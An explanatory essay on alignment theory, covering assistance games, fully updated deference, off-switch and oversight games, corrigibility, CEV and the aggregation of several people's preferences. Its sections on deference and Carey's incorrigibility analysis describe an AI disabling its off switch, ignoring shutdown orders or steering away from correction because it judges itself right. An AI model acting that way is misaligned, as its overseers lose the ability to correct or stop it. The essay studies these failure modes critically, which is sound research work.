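An assistance game gives the robot an incentive to reduce its uncertainty, but that uncertainty is also its reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as an attempt by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to convince Russell's research centre at Berkeley that the centre's approach won't work.

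The article *updated deference* describes an AI that thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which one. If it starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, it should conclude that the first is wrong and welcome shutdown, since the programmers will go on to pursue the right one. But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, work out the right function by watching people, and pursue that function itself, probably more effectively than they could.

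The AI may therefore resist well before it has finished learning. In the example of the text message, suppose the robot could disable its switch, find out U by surveying residents, and send the message only if U is positive. It would get 18 with no risk of human error, compared with 18 − 26p if it waited for the officer. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the robot gains 1.3 by going around her, minus the cost of the survey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they call it an important limitation that the officer's decision is the only source of information about U in their model.

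The robot may also be wrong about what it has learned. Suppose the message would reveal which residents had sought treatment, and its true value is −30, but the robot's set of possible preferences doesn't include a concern for privacy. After studying all the evidence, the robot is certain that U is between 5 and 15. If the officer then reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake, because it gives zero probability to a negative U and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. It therefore has no reason to accept correction, however badly it has misunderstood her. The 2022 essay has a more extreme example, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what the colour is. The AI might defer to people about the colour, but it wouldn't learn from their answer that nobody wants the paperclips.

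*updated deference* argues that giving the AI an uncertainty that never goes away also fails. If people's behaviour carries no information about the right utility function, the AI has no reason to expect them to pursue it better than the AI would. If no possible observation could settle which utility function is right, the AI will eventually stop looking and maximize the average of the remaining candidates, as if that average were a fixed goal. The designers also couldn't easily replace the AI's prior later, because the AI would judge the new prior by the old one.

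The missing piece is an AI that treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that its own reasoning will reach the wrong conclusion, even after it accounts for that evidence. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. The article suggests the comparison as a direction for further research but offers no design based on it.

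### Obedience with a mistaken model

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied obedience over many orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a human who knows her own preferences, θ, gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks she would prefer. They prove that the best robot is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and it eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her. A less rational human has more to gain from this in the end, but her orders are noisier evidence of her preferences, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

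These proofs assume that the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the robot considered too many or too few features of each action. A robot that considered irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. A robot that overlooked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if it had followed every order.

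The health officer's case shows why. Suppose her robot's model includes only deaths and costs. Of three drug policies, the first is best on both counts, the third is worst on both, and the second is exactly halfway between. The officer orders the second because it respects people's freedom. No way of weighting deaths and costs makes the second policy the single best choice, so the robot can't represent her reason and won't carry out her order.

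Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey for a trial period, test whether the orders fit its model, and keep obeying if they don't. In their simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features without harming the others.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault the check would miss. Suppose a software error makes the robot treat two actions as the same, and it always performs the worse one. The robot will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, it will ignore every order to shut down.

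In his main example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the human expects to lose overall whatever she does.

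Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the robot treats the order as information about θ, and no value of θ would lead it to stop. Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the robot to obey the order. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works until the faulty robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which she can shut it down. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing is fragile, because the robot will then avoid the button for even a tiny benefit.

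Carey argued that people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being free of errors. He wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that the robot would have no incentive to remove. He thought such a system could probably be described within an assistance game, but he didn't provide one.

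### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational human, the robot may have reason to bypass her. The original game assumes that she knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

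| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user refuses when she has version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees when she has version 2.0, where it is +2, so the overall average is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible. Always asking does worse even though the user makes no mistake, because she can't tell which code she is approving.

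Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a human without loss if its observations add nothing to hers, and never needs to defer if her observations add nothing to its own. The second result is close to fully updated deference, and it holds even when the human is perfectly rational. Telling the human more or the AI less does not always lead to more deference, and they construct cases in which either change makes the AI defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also reduce deference, although it never lowers the reward they share.

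*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, provided four conditions hold. One of these also requires shared knowledge, since the agent has to know what the human observes. Another is that the human must never request shutdown unnecessarily. A city's health officer and a machine that has read every medical journal are unlikely to meet either condition.

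### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models oversight without relying on uncertainty about preferences. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and she is overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the human doesn't lose by it.

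The proof needs two conditions. First, the game must have a *potential*, a single function Φ that changes by the same amount as a player's expected total whenever that player alone changes strategy. Second, the human must not benefit from the AI's asking, apart from any change in Φ. If the AI gains by acting instead of asking, Φ rises by the same amount. The human's total is Φ plus a remainder that, by the second condition, doesn't fall when the AI acts, so her total can't fall.

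The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, but then the theorem is almost trivial, because anything the AI gains is also a gain for her. The hard part is making the AI's reward match what she cares about. Overman and Bayati calculate that if each player's reward differs from a common one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ again discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so small mismatches can add up to a large loss.

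In their experiments, the shared reward included a penalty for unsafe actions and a small penalty for asking and overseeing. They trained two language models, one as the AI and one in place of the human, on tasks such as giving house guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky decision points and 3.9% of the safe ones. This is encouraging for everyday tasks where people agree on what counts as risky, but the researchers had specified the risks in advance. An AI trained this way would ask before texting the drug warning only if somebody had already realized that privacy was at stake.

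### Is the final refusal harmful?

A supporter of assistance games can reply that a robot does nothing wrong if it stops deferring once it really does know better. If U is in fact between 5 and 15, an officer who blocks the message is making a mistake by her own standards, and the robot helps her by sending it. *updated deference* accepts this. If designers had a prior that would reliably lead a superintelligence to people's true values, they could let it improve itself as fast as it liked. They wouldn't need to program caution separately, because they could tell the young AI that the world is fragile and that it would do better after another month of learning, and it would choose to wait.

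Once CEV has finished extrapolating, it has no more reason than a fully updated robot to obey somebody who objects. So anyone who takes CEV as the standard can't fault assistance games for the refusal itself. CEV does have a safeguard that assistance games lack, since people's extrapolated wishes can end or replace it. But the machine learns those wishes from its own extrapolation. If the extrapolation is faulty, a crowd demanding that the machine stop may have no more effect than the officer's switch.

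The reply therefore succeeds only if the prior is correct, which is very hard to achieve. The prior has to include people's real values among the possibilities and relate them correctly to behaviour, a relation that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be learned from observation alone. *updated deference* notes that such a prior could be much simpler than a full description of human values, but that as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed. It mentions CEV as an informal proposal, but expresses doubt that anyone could write it as a simple function of what a machine observes. Designers with a correct prior would thus have solved most of the problem that made them look for a substitute for CEV.

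The designers can roughly calculate how confident in the robot's prior they would need to be to want it to ignore the officer. Suppose she is wrong 5% of the time. If the prior is right and U averages 10, waiting for her yields 9.5, so ignoring her gains 0.5. If the prior is wrong and the message is really worth −30, waiting yields −1.5 and ignoring her yields −30, a loss of 28.5. The designers should therefore want the robot to ignore her only if they are more than 28.5/29, or about 98%, sure that its prior is right. The robot can't make this calculation itself, because it has no probability for the possibility that all its hypotheses are wrong.

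### Corrigibility as an aim in itself

Designers could instead try to make a machine accept correction whatever it believes about U. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* in 2015 for a system that, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes them, "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The machine doesn't have to agree with the correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates their requirements, which include a tendency to repair broken safety measures. A corrigible robot would repair its off switch even if it were certain that U lies between 5 and 15 and so gained nothing from the repair.

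It is hard to make a goal-seeking machine defer. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even at a loss to themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown, because people might want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

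*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's own approach as building an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time. This neutrality doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective, so more learning wouldn't remove it. The officer's inability to rank a drug ban against legal sale made it hard for a robot to model her with a single utility function, but a similar gap in the machine's own preferences is useful here.

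When its prior is right, a corrigible robot loses an average of 0.5 utility per message by deferring to an officer who is wrong 5% of the time. In this example, that loss is worth accepting as protection against a wrong prior if the designers are less than 98% sure of the prior. The designers must also decide whose orders count, or the car will stop when a toddler tells it to. Corrigibility can give people time to reflect, but it doesn't replace idealized deliberation. If Fred controls the switch, a corrigible robot will stop when he tells it to, even if the robot is trying to keep him from killing Steve. An assistance game at least tries to work out what people want.

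## One principal or all of humanity

In their original form, all four substitutes take their answers, ratings or preferences from one person, so they don't have to weigh one person's wishes against another's. CEV counts everyone, so Yudkowsky had to explain what the machine should do when people's extrapolated wishes conflict.

### How CEV handles disagreement

Yudkowsky uses the spread, muddle and distance of people's wishes to judge when to stop extrapolating, and they also affect how the machine handles disagreement. Fred's wish for a banana tomorrow shows spread if the machine can predict only a 30% chance that he will want one. It is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one.

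The machine acts where many people's wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also sets a lower bar for blocking something than for bringing it about, especially when the wishes involved are hard for people today to understand. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, the machine shouldn't push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

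This rule is hard to apply to the city's drug policy, because a ban blocks sales and a veto blocks the ban. Yudkowsky would compare how narrow a range of futures each choice aims for or rules out, but he gives no way to measure this narrowness.

He soon doubted the rules himself. A procedure that starts by requiring compromise might always require it, so he decided that a strong enough agreement might need to rewrite the procedure outright. This leaves minorities exposed. He conceded that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. When a questioner objected that some rights should hold whatever the majority wants, he replied that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong.

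### Would people's reflective wishes converge?

How often CEV would act depends on how much people would agree after reflection. There are good reasons to expect some agreement. Many moral disputes rest on factual ones, such as whether a particular drug kills people, and extrapolation would settle those. People also have similar brains, and societies that once accepted slavery now condemn it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that such evidence is weak. People agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and a life designed for maximum pleasure may look very different from one designed to satisfy preferences. People have also done very little moral reflection so far,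 and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot may be far apart after 100 miles.

Two people who agree that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are best. Each person also has to choose how to reflect, including how far to depart from their first intuitions. Forethought sees little reason for these choices to lead to the same conclusions unless one way of reflecting is objectively correct. Agreement is more likely if there is an objectively correct morality, but people may find that morality so alien that they refuse to act on it.

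However, Forethought sets a demanding standard by asking whether people would agree closely enough to reach a nearly ideal future, whereas CEV needs only enough agreement to choose a next step. The walking analogy also treats reflection as partly random, but correcting a false belief about overdose deaths isn't. The case against convergence is strongest for wishes at long distance, which supports Yudkowsky's preference for stopping at medium distance.

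A participant in the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argued that extrapolation itself makes people's wishes diverge, because people differ so much in who they wish they were. The participant suggested finding humanity's coherent wishes before extrapolating. But this would combine the residents' wishes while some of them still wrongly believed that the drug kills.

Some disagreements could also be about who should have a say. In April 2026, *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasted people who think a great future must have recognizably human values with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. CEV starts with the humans alive today, so a supporter of the second view might consider that starting point biased.

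### Three residents, three policies

A group might still have no collective preference after full reflection. Suppose three residents have finished reflecting on the drug. Ana wants as few people as possible to use it. Ben wants adults to be free to buy it, preferably with safety checks. Cleo wants the city to leave people alone, but would rather ban the drug than let the city profit from selling licences.

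| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Licences | Open sale |
| Ben | Licences | Open sale | Ban |
| Cleo | Open sale | Ban | Licences |

Ana and Cleo prefer a ban to licences, Ana and Ben prefer licences to open sale, and Ben and Cleo prefer open sale to a ban. Every policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each resident's ranking is consistent. If the city votes on two policies and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the policy.

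The order of the votes also gives residents a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the city first compares a ban with licences. If everyone votes honestly, the ban wins and then loses to open sale, Ana's last choice. If Ana instead votes for licences, her second choice, over the ban, they win both rounds.

As *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) recounts, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that under any non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Their theorem assumes that people may have any preferences and that the rule doesn't use chance. Charging people for their influence can make honest reporting their best option in some settings, but *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) proves that this fails when people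 share one outcome and care even slightly about each other's welfare.

In principle, CEV would avoid the incentive to lie because it works from people's minds instead of their votes. It would still have to break the cycle by comparing how strongly Ana, Ben and Cleo feel, or leave the choice open. The substitutes learn from what people say and do, so they face both problems if they serve several people.

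### Adding people to HCH and approval-direction

Designers could replace the health officer at every node of the HCH tree with a committee. Its members could argue with one another, which would restore some of the growing together that is part of CEV. But Cotra's method of finding a house by knockout tournament assumes that comparisons are consistent. If the committee were Ana, Ben and Cleo, and they compared policies by majority vote, the winner would depend on which policies were paired first.

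Another option is to fill the tree with copies of many residents. They would have different blind spots, so they would catch some mistakes that copies of the officer would all miss. However, a mixed tree loses the advantage Wei Dai saw in copies of one person, that they all want the same thing. If Ana asks a copy of Cleo for evidence about licences, the copy has a motive to slant it. Somebody must also decide how many copies each resident gets and who sits at the top.

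In iterated amplification, these decisions would be harder to see. A model trained to imitate answers from Ana, Ben and Cleo in equal numbers might recommend each one's favourite policy about a third of the time. Training it on the average of their scores instead would favour the answer with the highest average, which would amount to pooling approval ratings.

An approval-directed agent could take the action with the highest total rating. Suppose the residents rate the policies as follows:

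| | Ban | Licences | Open sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Licences, Cleo's least favourite option, win. If she raises her rating of the ban from 0.5 to 1, the ban wins with a total of 2. Christiano's agent would predict these ratings, but if Cleo would exaggerate when asked, an accurate prediction would include the exaggeration. Designers could tell the agent to predict her sincere opinion, but its evidence would include earlier ratings that she may also have exaggerated.

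The scale also involves a moral decision, because it treats Ana's strongest feeling as equal to Ben's. And the designers have to choose what the ratings measure. Forethought points out that giving people what they want can produce very different results from pooling their best guesses about what is right. Cleo might want open sale for herself but still guess that licences are the right policy for the city.

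### Assistance games with several principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends assistance games to one robot that serves many people with different reward functions. The robot tries to maximize a combined score, such as the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of whoever is worst off, but each person tries to maximize only her own reward. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a person may gain by teaching the robot something false.

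In a follow-up with nearly the same title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) derived the best way to mislead a robot that tries to match people's average behaviour. With N people, someone who wants the average to be x should demonstrate Nx minus the sum of what the others demonstrate, or as close to that as possible. Suppose Ana wants the city to spend 60% of its drug budget on treatment and Ben wants 30%. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot chooses 45%. If Ana instead demonstrates 2 × 60 − 30 = 90%, it chooses the 60% she wants. Once Ben exaggerates too, Ana ends up demonstrating 100% and Ben 0%, so the robot chooses 50% and learns little about what either of them wants.

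The follow-up also shows that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so designers can't assume manipulation will be too difficult. It compares such exaggeration with the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters fed Tay extreme messages, and within 24 hours it was making racist remarks.

Whether someone benefits from lying about their preferences can depend on what the other person values. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues simulated two people on a small grid and kept one person's preferences fixed. She did best by being honest when the other person valued one of the things she valued, and by distorting her demonstration when the other person valued something she didn't care about at all.

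Even if people are completely honest, the robot may not learn enough from their choices. Suppose two people value policy A at 0.6 and policy B at 0.4, while a third values B at 1 and A at 0. The robot sees two people choose A and one choose B. Policy B has the higher total value, 1.8 against 1.2, but the choices don't show how strongly each person feels. The same paper proves that a robot with several principals can go on losing value indefinitely this way even if they all choose perfectly. A robot with a single principal who chooses perfectly loses no value.

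Both papers suggest reducing the incentive to lie by having people receive the outcomes of their own demonstrations. Suppose three people vote, the most popular option wins, and a random draw settles ties. Ana values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth about 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice is worth 0.4, so she gains by lying. If she also receives the option she votes for, and it counts as much as the group's result, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the share of possible valuations that could make lying worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9.

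The remedy works best when people get most of their reward from their own actions, which is when the robot's decision matters least to them. It suits a group of people who take turns operating a machine, but not a city's drug policy, because Ana can't live under a ban while Ben lives next door under a licensing scheme.

### One assistant for each person

Designers could instead give everyone their own assistant and let people settle their conflicts through bargaining and politics. Each assistant would have one principal, as in the original assistance game, so no engineer would have to decide how many weak preferences outweigh a strong one.

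Bargaining can also produce options that nobody put to a vote. Cleo objects to licences because the city would profit from them. If Ben's assistant proposed giving the licence fees to a charity, she might prefer that to a ban, which would remove the cycle. Forethought describes similar trades between people with different moral concerns, such as Bob agreeing to recycle if Annie stops littering. It expects very capable AI to find many more of these deals and to make reliable contracts. The gains are smaller when people, such as worshippers of rival gods, want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

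Yudkowsky rejected the idea of starting with a machine that serves each person's extrapolated wishes separately. The programmers would still have to define who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and nobody could later correct their mistakes. A collective procedure could choose to become an individual one, but he thought the reverse was impossible. This objection is strong against a superintelligence that enforces the arrangement forever, but weaker against assistants that operate under ordinary law, because people can change the law.

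The more serious difficulty is that bargaining reflects existing power. In Nash bargaining, a standard model, two sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose two residents are dividing 100 units of money. If neither would get anything without a deal, they take 50 each. If one could get 60 without a deal and the other only 10, the model divides the remaining 30 equally, and they end up with 75 and 25. Good assistants would help the residents reach this deal but wouldn't make it more equal.

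A loyal assistant might also make threats. In Forethought's example, Alice could extract concessions from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, because he cares about them and she doesn't. If she carried out the threat, the animals would suffer over a dispute they had no part in.

Animals and people who aren't born yet can't instruct an assistant. Forethought adds that designers could create digital minds that never complain, even if they were treated wrongly. CEV as first stated doesn't count any of these groups directly either, but it does count what living people, including those with nothing to bargain with, would want for them after reflection. It would also count the wishes of a drug user too ill to tell an assistant what he wanted. In a bargain, he would depend on what others were willing to give up for him.

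## Leaving the reflection to real people over time

The best defence of the practical proposals as substitutes for CEV is that they only need to produce a corrigible assistant. Real people can then do the reflecting themselves, over years or centuries, while the assistant protects them and their options, so the proposals don't need to compute what people would want after reflection. If the assistant can keep both Ana and Ben safe and free to decide later, nobody has to settle today how much her wishes should count against his.

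The defence rests on four premises:

- People today can judge whether they are still in control.
- The assistant can gain resources on their behalf and hold on to them.
- Nothing distorts people's reflection along the way.
- People can still reverse the mistakes they make early on.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two things researchers may mean by an AI that learns what someone wants. An ambitious learner works out her preferences about the very long term. If she died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. A narrow learner works out what she is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors that she would recognize as errors, but a theory about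 her deeper values won't lead it to pursue short-term goals wildly different from hers. *What is narrow value learning?* instead calls learning narrow if it produces the right behaviour in a limited domain but isn't expected to work in new circumstances.

CEV is extremely ambitious. Christiano thinks ambitious learning is hard partly because people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. He doubts that people have a single preference in many of these cases.

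He also raises the obvious objection to the narrow approach. A clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than any person, and people will eventually want to use those plans. He replies that some narrow goals are already far-reaching. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources, and understand the world and their own wishes better. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals without taking a position on population ethics. It could also catch mistakes in people's deliberation, such as a misread table, without a theory of their values.

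A narrow assistant might help the city by paying for drug testing, keeping good records and making sure that both a ban and legal sale remain possible. It wouldn't need to know which is right. But the drug has to be either legal or illegal in the meantime, and a resident who dies of an overdose this year won't benefit from a decision the city reaches in ten years. Postponing the question reduces the number of irreversible decisions but doesn't eliminate them.

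### Why Christiano expects corrigibility to last

Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the word more broadly than Soares and his colleagues did. In this sense, a corrigible assistant helps people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it is doing, make better decisions, and keep control of their resources. It also helps them ensure that later systems do the same.

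Christiano argues that an assistant that acts on people's short-term preferences will be corrigible if they want it to be, because wanting a working off switch is itself a short-term preference. When the health officer presses the switch, the assistant stops because she prefers it to stop. That reason doesn't depend on uncertainty about her values, so learning more about them doesn't remove it, whereas in fully updated deference it does. He also thinks the assistant could be wrong about a great deal and still predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her.

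He contrasts this with a machine that has learned her long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves them. If the values it has learned differ even slightly from hers, the two become adversaries. He expects the same in assistance games, where the robot's model of her will inevitably contain some error.

The other half of his argument concerns the systems that an AI helps to build. Most agents would prefer successors that share their preferences, so they would pass on any distortion in them. A corrigible assistant with an imperfect idea of what the officer wants still knows that she would like it to understand her better, so it builds successors that do. Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam that they could fall off at any moment.

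As an invented example, suppose each generation of AI adds 1 unit of distortion, and a corrigible generation also removes a quarter of what it inherits. The distortion settles at 4 units, because three quarters of 4 plus 1 is 4. Without correction, it would reach 20 units after 20 generations. But suppose also that systems stop correcting themselves once the distortion exceeds 10. If it has settled at 4, a single accident that adds more than 6 units would end the correction, and the distortion would only grow from there. Designers would still have to prevent such accidents, but they could stop worrying about every small error. Christiano hopes for this tolerance of small errors in amplification, where each model's mistakes affect the training of the next.

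He admits that the picture is simplified, and that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the ravine. One critic imagined an assistant that resolves to help its supervisor in everything unless the supervisor someday tries to hurt a particular other person. The supervisor it knows would never do that, so the exception seems harmless and the assistant's daily behaviour stays the same, but it is no longer corrigible. The critic argued that corrigibility depends on motives, which nobody can reliably measure.

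Yudkowsky would not rely on corrigibility unless people could write down its principle and check it, because an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weak might apply the same principle in extreme ways once it was smarter. Christiano replied that the principle would shape how the AI reasons, and that the AI would not reconsider it. But he granted that corrigibility learned from examples can fail when conditions change, and needs some other protection against this.

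Holding on to resources is also a problem. Advanced AIs may be able to make binding agreements with one another, but nobody can fully trust a promise from an assistant whose owner can overrule it. One suggestion in the discussion of the essay was to have a separate AI enforce treaties and answer to a court. Until somebody designed a court that all sides trust, corrigible assistants might lose out to AIs that nobody can overrule.

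### Handing judgment to a later self

An assistant that gathers resources for people needs a way to tell whether it has done so well, and they may not understand enough to judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a scheme for this. The scheme assumes a solution to the report's main problem, which is how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, including things that the person asking can't see. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) have since defined that problem formally, using diagrams that relate what an agent observes and does to its training.

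Even with a solution, the officer couldn't just ask how good an action's consequences would be. The report aims only for honesty about questions that have clear answers and that she can understand. Judging the distant future may require ideas nobody has yet, for example about whether some alien form of life matters morally.

She therefore begins with the next 24 hours. She can ask the AI whether she will be alive, fed and unharmed, and she can decide whom to trust with the next judgment. By default she trusts herself a day later, though she might name somebody else if she were about to die or thought that person wiser. Tomorrow's officer chooses a delegate in the same way, and so on. Delegates late in the chain understand things that today's officer can't, and they can say how well the future has gone. The AI predicts all this and chooses its present action according to what the last delegates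 would say. Matching CEV's fifty years of growing up would take about 18,250 daily steps.

The report argues that an AI working for itself would have to plan for a similarly long chain, in which its copies gather resources for later copies, even though such chains sound impossible to predict. The only extra work for an AI serving people is to understand what they mean by safety and how they want to change.

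Christiano preferred this delegation scheme to his 2012 definition because even a powerful AI might be unable to reason about what a hypothetical person with an unlimited computer would write. The scheme requires only easy predictions about people and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need anyway. The people in the chain also live in the real world, with an AI protecting them. Ideally, they couldn't tell that they were in a possible future the AI was only considering, so they wouldn't start to think like people in a thought experiment.

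Wei Dai doubted that the predictions would be so easy. After thousands of choices, the chain might end with a person in a world the AI considers very improbable, and an AI can gain power without being able to predict improbable worlds. Christiano answered that he wanted delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. He was also worried about very alien delegates, partly because they would be hard for an AI to reason about.

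Dai also asked how anyone would get advice about today's choice from a person decades in the future who is busy with her own life. If the AI put a copy of her in a virtual room and explained the situation, she would know that she wasn't in the real world, which was the problem with the 2012 version. Christiano proposed asking her only what she wants her own future to be like. If the AI in her world hasn't gathered the resources to provide it, that world counts as a failure, and the AI tries a different action in the present.

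This led him to a difficulty he couldn't resolve. A wiser delegate might realize that something went badly wrong in her past. If she says so, the AI will choose another path and her world will never exist, so she may prefer to say that everything is fine. If delegates generally favour whichever world looks like their own, the AI also loses its reason to gather resources for them, because they will approve of a poor world as readily as a rich one. Christiano thought that rival ways of defining values have this problem even more severely, or avoid it only by being vague. He may be right about the rivals, but selfishness isn't the only motive for saying that everything is fine. Few parents would recommend a past in which their children were never born.

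The scheme at least allows a bad future to be rejected, because the AI only predicts it, whereas people who postpone their reflection in real life have to live with the future they get.

### Advertisements, atmospheres and arguments

A person can't check that nobody has manipulated her as easily as she can check that she has eaten or that nobody has shot her, and narrow honesty doesn't cover manipulation. In the report's example, someone sees a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen to promote paperclips. Five years later, he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them, never noticing anything wrong.

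In their report, Christiano, Xu and Cotra suggest averaging his ratings over all the advertisements he might have seen. Beforehand, he doesn't care which one he watches. Suppose there are 1,000, and only the one the marketer chose would make him rate a world of paperclips at 1. After any of the other 999, he would rate it at 0. The average is 0.001, so the AI won't treat paperclips as what he wants, and nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked.

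The same method fails if normal conditions are rare. In another of the report's examples, 990 of 1,000 possible atmospheres slowly drive people mad, so averaging would favour the opinions of the mad. The report therefore adds a presumption in favour of conditions like those people are adapted to. That seems sensible for air, but it is much less clear which conditions are healthy for moral reflection, and a presumption in favour of familiar surroundings would have kept the ancient Greeks as they were.

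Dai worries more broadly that human values may work only in familiar conditions. People manage in everyday life without knowing where anyone's reflection would lead, but he points out that they rarely expose one another to drastic changes of circumstance. Advanced AI could change circumstances quickly and produce arguments designed to persuade.

In one exchange with Christiano, he imagined an attacker who tells an AI to keep talking to Christiano, in the attacker's name, until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Christiano thought that recognizing such a message takes about as much sophistication as composing it. In his argument, X is the judgment he would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ is the judgment he actually reaches, and X″ is his assistant's best guess about X. The attacker's message shifts X′. But if the assistant knows everything the attacker knows,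 it can foresee the shift and discount it, so the attacker can't move X″ in any predictable direction.

He conceded that nobody has defined ideal deliberation, which leaves X undefined. The argument also creates a problem for corrigibility. If Ana changes her mind about the ban and her assistant concludes that she was manipulated, it can protect her earlier view only by discounting what she says now.

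Dai was most concerned about philosophical arguments, because neither a person nor an assistant may be able to find the error in one. Suppose the attacker writes ten remarks that a sincere person might make and sends the one that moves the person most towards some conclusion. If sincere remarks move the person by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the strongest of ten moves them by about 1.5. Five such messages add up to about 7.7, while five sincere ones would rarely exceed 4.5, so an assistant that could measure these effects would soon suspect manipulation. But if the conclusion is true, sincere remarks will also tend to move the person towards it. To tell manipulation from a good argument, the assistant has to know how far an honest discussion would move the person, which requires knowing a good deal about the answer.

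Christiano's preferred solution was for people to put off moral deliberation until the most rapid technological change is over. He worried that they would instead keep arguing online and tell their assistants not to interfere.

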